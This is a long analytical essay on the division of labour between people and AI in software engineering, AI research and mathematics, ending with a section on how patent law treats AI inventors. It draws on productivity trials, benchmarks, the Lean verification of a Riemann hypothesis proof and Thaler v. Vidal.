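By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many people were approving requests without reading them. It then made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that people who must approve every action would end up doing so without scrutiny.

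The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. A plan is easier to judge than the latest in a long series of commands, and a bad plan wastes more time than a bad command. So people let a machine supervise the individual steps but kept supervising the direction of the work themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These percentages are approximate because an AI model judged from the transcripts who had made each decision. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person, where people presumably decide less.

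Knowing the subject helped people more than knowing how to code. Software professionals achieved a verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and people in other occupations did so in 29%. But across all sessions, people who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded only 15% of the time, about half as often as people with at least an intermediate understanding. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can direct an agent well without knowing a programming language.

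### A trial that developers didn't want to join

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had made them faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly a warning against relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

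METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because so many developers objected to working without AI that some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

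AI would probably have helped most with these missing tasks, so the real gain was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason to avoid slow work.

The refusals are good evidence of reliance. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But developers who prefer to work with AI haven't necessarily lost the ability to work without it. To find out, METR would need to give them comparable tasks without AI in different years.

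In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in the first trial.

### Decide, execute and deliver

Narayanan explains why faster coding may not make the whole job much faster. In his July 2026 keynote, on the website AI as Normal Technology, he divides software engineering into three layers:

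- Deciding means finding out what customers need, planning the work and writing a specification.
- Executing means writing and debugging the code.
- Delivering means testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it.

He says that AI speeds up execution but not the other two layers, and that execution was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. Suppose a new feature takes 30 hours, with ten in each layer. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the feature takes 21 hours. Even if the coding takes no time, the feature still takes 20 hours, so the engineer is at most 1.5 times as productive.

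This is hard to reconcile with what people at AI companies report. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. At that rate, the 30-hour feature would take seven and a half hours, including decisions and delivery. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's study did, and Anthropic thinks they did to some extent. Coding may also take up more of their time than Narayanan assumes.

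Another possibility is that AI has started to speed up delivery. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's service. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Narayanan puts this kind of maintenance in the delivery layer. An AI reviewer also examines proposed changes to Anthropic's code before the company accepts them. Anthropic tested it on older code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

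Accountability is harder to speed up, because a manager can sign for a release in a second but needs much longer to understand ten thousand lines of code that an agent wrote overnight. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem because they had to take over a process they had stopped following.

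The evidence about who makes the decisions fits Narayanan's account better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that high-level planning made up a very small share of the text its researchers' agents produced. This is weak evidence by itself because a short plan can determine weeks of work. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and choose which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

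### Can people leave an agent alone?

An agent that can do a task may still be too unreliable to do it unattended. Narayanan's group measured reliability separately from accuracy, using ten to twelve metrics in four categories. The first, consistency, is whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, calibration is whether it can tell if it did the task correctly, and operational safety is whether people can recover from its failures.

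Consistency makes the largest difference to how a company can use an agent. Two agents could each score 70% on an ordinary benchmark but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, its owner can give it the tasks it completes and do the others by hand. The other might have a 70% chance of completing any task. It would succeed in all five of five runs of the same task only 17% of the time, and nobody would know in advance which runs would fail.

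Narayanan reported that models from three leading companies became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Models may have improved since his talk. He also argued that reliability isn't always desirable, because someone who wants help with a story would rather the assistant suggest something different each time.

From these results he concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work where the stakes are high, and run automatically. An aircraft's autopilot runs automatically where the stakes are high, but it does only one kind of job. A general-purpose model can help with an important contract if a lawyer checks the draft. It can rename holiday photos unattended because little depends on the result.

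Anthropic's data mostly fit this rule. In its February study, Anthropic found that about 73% of agents' actions through its service for software developers seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic has automated the approval of individual actions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

However, the rule only makes sense if having a person involved makes a high-stakes task safer. Somebody who approves 97% of requests may be doing little more than clicking. A company that relies on such a person has almost automated a high-stakes job with a general-purpose agent, even if its procedures require human approval.

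### Jobs and beginners

Narayanan says the data completely contradict the idea that companies will need only a tenth as many software engineers if agents make each one ten times as productive. When he and his colleagues examined companies that blamed AI for layoffs, every one was under financial pressure and had found AI a convenient excuse. He adds that the number of software engineers has grown about 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, because each better tool led people to want more software.

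This is good evidence that AI has not already made the profession unnecessary, but it shows little about beginners, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anybody off. The long-run growth came from tools that still needed a programmer to operate them, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of agents that need much less human operation. Economists would need to compare hiring of new graduates and experienced engineers at similar companies that adopted agents at different times to test the transition view's prediction about entry-level work.

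There are some reasons to worry about entry-level jobs. In a normal career, as Anthropic describes it, people start with tasks somebody else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they get a goal and choose the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth solving. Agents are best at the tasks beginners usually get. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

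OpenAI reports that its researchers, when surveyed, were willing to give up 40% of their team's staff (the median answer) to keep the best coding agents for three months. Nobody had to act on their answer, so the survey is a better measure of enthusiasm for agents than of how many people the company will employ.

Beginners may also get less help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers probably got faster answers from an agent, but newcomers lost a chance to watch an experienced person diagnose a problem.

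Predictions about the profession agree more than they appear to. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, expected the title "software engineer" to start disappearing by the end of the year. Cherny thought everyone would write software and spend more time deciding what to build. Narayanan similarly expects coding-only jobs to lose out to jobs that include all three layers. They disagree about how much people will need to understand. Cherny still checked the code Claude wrote for him, but said that in a year or two it wouldn't matter whether engineers understood the underlying principles, whereas Narayanan thinks that understanding is part of the job.

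### Choosing the next experiment

People who expect judgment to remain human work often mention research taste, the ability to pick good problems, design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two. AI models and people were given eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data, and up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

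The model or person chose which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer wrote and ran the code in every case, which separated judgment from coding skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If an expert reached a score after 20 hours of computing and a model reached it after ten, the model was twice as efficient.

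Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), even though the comparison set the model's average performance against the best human attempt at each problem. Each attempt with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among the leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the experiment shows only that Opus 5.5 outperformed experts working alone. It doesn't show whether an expert using Opus 5.5 would outperform Opus 5.5 alone, which matters more for the tool view.

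A clear scoring rule also made the work easier. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the rule from two older models, which had to guess what a good result would be. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with only four problems this could be due to chance. If Opus 5.5 lost as much, it would be about level with the best experts, who had the scoring rule.

Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much results varied by chance. The strongest experts measured this first, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. Most people and the better models succeeded by combining or adapting known methods.

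### Answering an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no score to guide them. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

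The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their initial hypotheses also resembled the original authors'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

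AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with better data. So AI was better at spotting weaknesses than at knowing which ones were fatal. But the AI reviewers may have been less perceptive than they seem, because nobody tested whether they would have accepted a good paper.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor also co-wrote the study, and the result suits their view. Still, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, along with the agent's logs for the paper that is now public, so other experts can judge the work. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems recurred.

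| Study | What people supplied | What the AI had to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a score after each attempt | The experiments and the conclusions | Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best experts |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | The hypotheses, the methods and a standard for a good answer | The original authors rejected both papers |

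The older model used by Kirgis and colleagues does not alone explain the apparent conflict between these results, because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested that model, Opus 4.8. When it had a score, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, too small a difference to rule out a tie. Experts rejected the papers it produced without one.

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 supports this explanation. Agents investigated how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people closed 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

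### Choosing the problem

None of these studies tested whether AI can decide which problem deserves attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would lead to useful results, so a model with unusual but good taste would score badly.

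Choosing the next step within a project is easier. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done. Another AI model judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic only picked moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Claude usually chooses better than they do. But it does suggest that AI could help researchers notice some of their mistakes.

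Some researchers at OpenAI have started to share credit for ideas with Codex. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, said people had come up with all the central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said a key idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Some thought agents lacked taste, while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

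Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that companies should build AI for this kind of conversation. They want developers to train and test models for their ability to work with human researchers at every stage, including the choice of problems. They think this would produce faster progress than trying to remove people, and that people could steer the research more safely. But they expect AI eventually to outperform people at everything we can measure. At that point, people might slow the research down, and a company would need to value human control enough to accept the delay.

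### Which view fits software so far

The tool view's prediction about roles has largely been right so far. People spend more of their effort specifying and evaluating, and subject knowledge helps them more than coding skill. Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers also suggest that someone still has to recognise when an answer is good enough.

However, the transition view allows for the same roles during a centaur phase, and it fits the speed of delegation better. At Anthropic, the share of code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months, though other organisations will probably take longer. AI has also taken over some of the checking, which people would still control under the tool view, even if they didn't do all of it.

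Falling employment among evaluators would be strong evidence for the transition view, but companies may keep evaluators for years after their work stops helping. Anthropic's records could show a change sooner. People currently make about 70% of planning decisions and reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic could let Claude carry out a random sample of the rejected plans in a safe copy of the project, then have experts compare the results with those of the plans people preferred. If the rejected plans began to work just as well, people would still be choosing the plans but would no longer be improving the results.

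## Mathematics in 2026: who did the thinking

Mathematicians can usually tell more clearly than software companies whether an idea works, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can now check it. A software company may need months to find out whether a rejected plan would have worked. Many mathematicians also state in their papers what AI contributed, so outsiders can often tell which ideas came from a person.

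Between August and November 2026, AI helped people find record-breaking elliptic curves, prove the Riemann hypothesis and design a faster algorithm for a classic network problem. How much the people contributed varied widely.

### Record curves from an old technique

An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. Number theorists look for its rational points, where both coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two of them usually meets the curve at a third. For instance, the line through (−1, 4) and (2, 5) meets this curve again at (−8/9, 109/27). A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to produce all the others in this way. The curve y² = x³ + 17 has rank 2. Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves can grow without limit.

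Noam Elkies of Harvard found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. He and Zev Klagsbrun didn't reach 29 until 2024 (*New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record*, SoylentNews). On 20 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell reached 30 with an internal version of Claude. Three days later they reached 31 (*Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni*, Spider's Web, 2026). By November the record was 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) traces the technique behind these searches to Elkies' 2006 work.

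Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* prints part of the prompt for the first of the new records. Claude's task was to find a curve of rank at least 30 and submit the curve's coefficients and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points. These points prove that the rank is at least 30, and anyone can check them without trusting Claude or knowing how it searched, by putting them into the equation and testing with standard software whether they are independent.

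This is close to Narayanan's crane analogy, since Claude got further with a person's method than people had. Some of the jump from one new record in 18 years to two in three days may have come from computing power rather than greater ability. A higher record also doesn't settle whether ranks have a limit.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error in such estimates grows only a little faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million. The hypothesis itself is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

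Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated three times, there can be at most four solutions. Derivatives show how many times a zero repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument doesn't carry over to the primes.

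Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and steered Claude towards a similar arrangement for the real one. They tried to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To count primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes below a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

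Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had floated on the stock market the day before, so he had a reason to be generous to Claude. There is some evidence that his guidance mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it found a new partial result. But by November, Alpöge and Claude could also build on OpenAI's proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so his guidance may not explain the whole difference between August and November. OpenAI announced that proof on 6 October, and it also surprised experts, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

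A person working without AI may also have come close. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof on the same day as Alpöge, after almost 12 years of work. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, Masullo's former supervisor, found it credible, but Masullo said it was not ready to submit. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement to the proof of a more general version.

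### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns with cable as cheaply as possible. It can go through the possible links from cheapest to most expensive and add each one unless its two ends are already connected. The result is a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that reaches every town. This method always works, but doubling the number of links more than doubles the time needed to sort them by price. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found one that achieves this on average by making random choices. It was still an open question whether an algorithm could be that fast without them.

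On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does. In a statement quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

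Khanna's team contributed less to the ideas than Alpöge did, but they probably understand their result much better, because they simplified the argument, and that is hard to do without following it. So how much a person contributed to a discovery doesn't determine how well they understand it.

Other papers on network algorithms from the same month describe more back-and-forth between the person and the AI. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) studies how little information is needed to prove that a given way of splitting a network in two cuts links with the smallest possible total weight. The author had a proof for networks in which every pair of points has a link, and GPT-6 Astra extended it to all networks. Along the way, Astra developed a short certificate for a related problem. The author's suggestion to use this certificate inside a framework from an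 earlier paper clearly helped Astra find the argument that gave a much better result.

Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm for *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), and the authors replaced one of its components and simplified the rest. That is closer to what Khanna's team did. These statements depend on their authors' memories, but mathematicians have little reason to understate their own contributions.

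| | Elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31 | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Number theorists, who had chased the record for decades | Riemann in 1859, then Alpöge | Computer scientists, decades ago |
| Who supplied the main idea | Elkies | Alpöge for the direction, Claude for many of the decisive steps | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who carried it out | Claude, for Alpöge and Howell | Mostly Claude | GPT-6.2 Astra, then the authors, who simplified it |
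| Who checked it | Anyone with suitable software can | Several proof-checking programs, while people checked the statement | The authors |
| Who now understands it | Number theorists who know the technique | Nobody completely | The authors, and readers of their paper |

### How a computer checks 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it all.

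They could do this because checking a proof is much easier than finding or understanding one. For example, the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. A program can confirm each step by matching it to a rule of algebra, which requires no understanding of why the result matters. A longer proof needs more of these checks, but each is just as mechanical, and a single invalid step makes the whole proof fail.

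In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final checking. It can have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. One independent version finished checking Alpöge's proof in 28 minutes. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

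People still have to check that the computer has proved the right thing. If Alpöge had written his own version of the hypothesis and accidentally left out some of the zeros, Lean could have accepted a proof of something much easier. But he used a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. The statement is one line, so a mathematician can read it and the definitions it uses, and ignore the other 17 million lines.

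Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's. The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran some of the checks, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

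Human referees can rarely offer that much certainty. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were still only 99% sure of it. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014.

Lean also avoids the problem Bainbridge described, where people have to approve the work of a better decision-maker, because nobody has to judge whether Claude's steps look plausible. But this works only where exact rules determine what is correct, and medical diagnosis and company strategy have no such rules.

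### Making the proof readable

The original code was far longer than it needed to be. Alpöge himself called it "full of garbage obviously", and shorter versions of 300,000 and then 76,000 lines appeared within days, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed the shortest version with his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

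The shortened version is less than half a per cent of the original length, but at 40 lines a page it would still fill 1,900 pages. Its length is also a poor measure of how hard it is to understand, because part of the reduction came from "golfing", or making code as short as possible. A golfed line can be harder to read than the three lines it replaced.

A readable proof would have to show which steps contain the new ideas and which are routine. Rubinstein has released a draft that explains the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and Alpöge intends to write the argument up properly. He first said that a machine-written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called the number a joke. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000 if they work together,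 according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

For now, no human fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out. He was "super excited" about it but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Certainty without understanding

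In one sense, the proof extended human knowledge as soon as the checks finished. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a more general version of it. Alpöge's proof covers the general version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, so theorems that needed only this no longer depend on an assumption. One of them is that a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 always works, and people can now know this without understanding the new proof.

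But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and wanted a proof largely for what it would teach them. In March 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer "why?" at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The late William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly, not by meeting a quota of theorems. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him alongside Tao, who compared solving problems this way to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren.

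Tao's comparison is too pessimistic if people go back and study the proof. Alpöge's description already hints at a connection between Stepanov's repeated zeros and chains of theta lifts, and other mathematicians may be able to use that connection elsewhere. The proof may be too large to learn from now, like some of Krakauer's tools, but people can simplify and shorten it.

That takes time, and mathematicians won't do it for every proof. They have good reason to study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but much less reason to study most of the 706 results that, by Understanding AI's count, OpenAI released together in October. If nobody works through a proof, people can still use the theorem, but they don't learn the methods they would have learned by proving it. In that case, AI adds to what people know to be true, but it also replaces work that used to teach them those methods.

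David Turturian, who works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, used Claude Fable 5.2 to settle the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an 18-year-old question about the advantages of quantum computers. Aaronson said he didn't fully understand the proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Leading researchers have since explained the result, so the time between knowing a proof is correct and understanding it may sometimes be short.

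### What mathematicians expect to do

Tao's comments in 2026 show how quickly the outlook changed. In March, he discussed the prospect that people working with AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", in the words of a chapter title in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. In September, after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, he said he was "completely overwhelmed with an existential crisis in my field", according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026). He and 24 other Fields medallists signed a letter warning that AI could be destructive to mathematics. In October, he guessed that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by about 2050, but the proof came five weeks later.

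Tao worries most about what people lose when AI solves a problem for them, including insights, collaborations and ideas for new problems. He also thinks the rush to solve problems with AI is hurting young mathematicians, who can lose years of work when AI gets to their result first. Elisabeth Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that he and others want universities to rely more on oral examinations. This would be sensible, because a student who has to explain a proof aloud must understand it, even if AI found it.

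Others see AI as a better instrument. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, and expects more such pairs. Alpöge wrote that the proof felt partly like an ending, because he had lost a guiding light, but also like a dawn across science. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, many people in mathematics see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could alone.

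The jockey comparison suits the Riemann hypothesis better than the spanning tree result, most of which the AI seems to have found by itself. Scientific American reported in September that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In chess, people went on improving the machine's play for years after that match. Some mathematicians are clearly doing the same with AI's work now, but Khanna, Putterman and Song's statement suggests that on some problems people have already stopped contributing the main ideas.

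The same month, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said AI was still not making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. It is hard to say whether the Riemann proof contains such a leap until more people understand it. Given how wrong Tao's forecast was, mathematicians should be careful about building their careers on something AI supposedly can't do.

Aaronson noticed a different change. In a blog post of 25 November, he described AI as a standard part of research in his field. That month Yupan Liu had published an AI-assisted paper proving that QIP(2) = PSPACE, a statement about what a quantum computer can verify by exchanging messages with a powerful but untrustworthy one. Aaronson thought it would have been one of the top results of 2025 had it appeared then, but he had almost forgotten it within days. Universities hire and promote people largely for proving results, so researchers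 could lose much of their professional standing even if they keep all their skills.

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante expects the opposite. He draws on an experiment in which readers of a German newspaper tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Afterwards they trusted all news less, including their own paper, but visited its website more. Campante argues that trustworthy things become more valuable when they are scarce, so experts who can explain AI's proofs will become more valuable too.

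This is plausible for the next few years, since somebody has to turn 76,000 lines of code into an argument other people can use. But if AI learns to explain a proof as well as an expert can, mathematicians will lose this advantage too, though people may still want to understand mathematics for its own sake.

### The problems people chose

The strongest remaining argument for the tool view is that people chose all three problems and decided why they mattered. Primes are central to number theory, and finding the cheapest network is a basic problem in computing. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis is more important than an equally long theorem that nobody wants. In 2014, after graduating from Harvard, Alpöge told a Turkish television channel that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude worked on the problem because he and his colleagues asked it to.

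Even so, people may not always choose their questions independently of AI. The partial result that Anthropic reported in August was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. People therefore still decided whether the result was worth publishing, but they were judging a question that AI had come across rather than one they had posed.

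People may also get worse at choosing problems. All three problems date from a time when mathematicians found new questions by struggling with old ones. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues that this struggle produces new tools and unexpected questions, while AI models "just skip to the end", according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). The Week adds that some researchers have stopped publishing their open conjectures in case AI companies collect them. Defector similarly argues that good conjectures are in limited supply, and that mathematicians find new ones while trying to prove existing ones.

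If that is right, mathematicians can't hand over all the solving and expect to stay good at choosing problems. They would need to keep working on some problems themselves, even when a machine would finish sooner, much as pilots need to keep flying by hand.

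## Patents, copyright and legal privilege: where the law must say what AI is

Mathematicians can publish a theorem no matter who or what thought of it, and the minimum spanning tree paper credits an AI with the main ideas. But a patent application has to name an inventor, and a copyright needs an author. Judges and officials have therefore had to decide whether AI is a tool, and they have published their reasons.

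### What an inventor has to do

In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) collects the courts' definitions of conception, the mental act of forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive further research, so a general goal or a research plan is not enough.

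For example, wanting an umbrella that survives a gale is only a goal. A person has conceived an invention once they have worked out which joints should bend, how far, and what pulls them straight again, even if a workshop builds the first umbrella.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to get a machine recognised as an inventor. In July 2019 he applied for patents on a "Fractal Container" and a "Neural Flame", and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. He signed the inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf and filed a document that transferred its rights to himself. He said that he had contributed nothing to conceiving the inventions, and that any skilled person could have built them from DABUS's output.

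The patent office refused the applications. Thaler sued and eventually lost in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The judges wrote that they didn't need to ponder "metaphysical matters", because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". That word ordinarily means a human being, and the Act refers to the individual as "himself or herself", never "itself". The court did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, or whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

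The patent office had not disputed Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, so the judges had to assume that a machine had done all the inventing. They still ruled that it wasn't an inventor. If Thaler was right that a skilled person could build the inventions from DABUS's output, that output was as complete as the law requires a conception to be, but no human mind had formed it.

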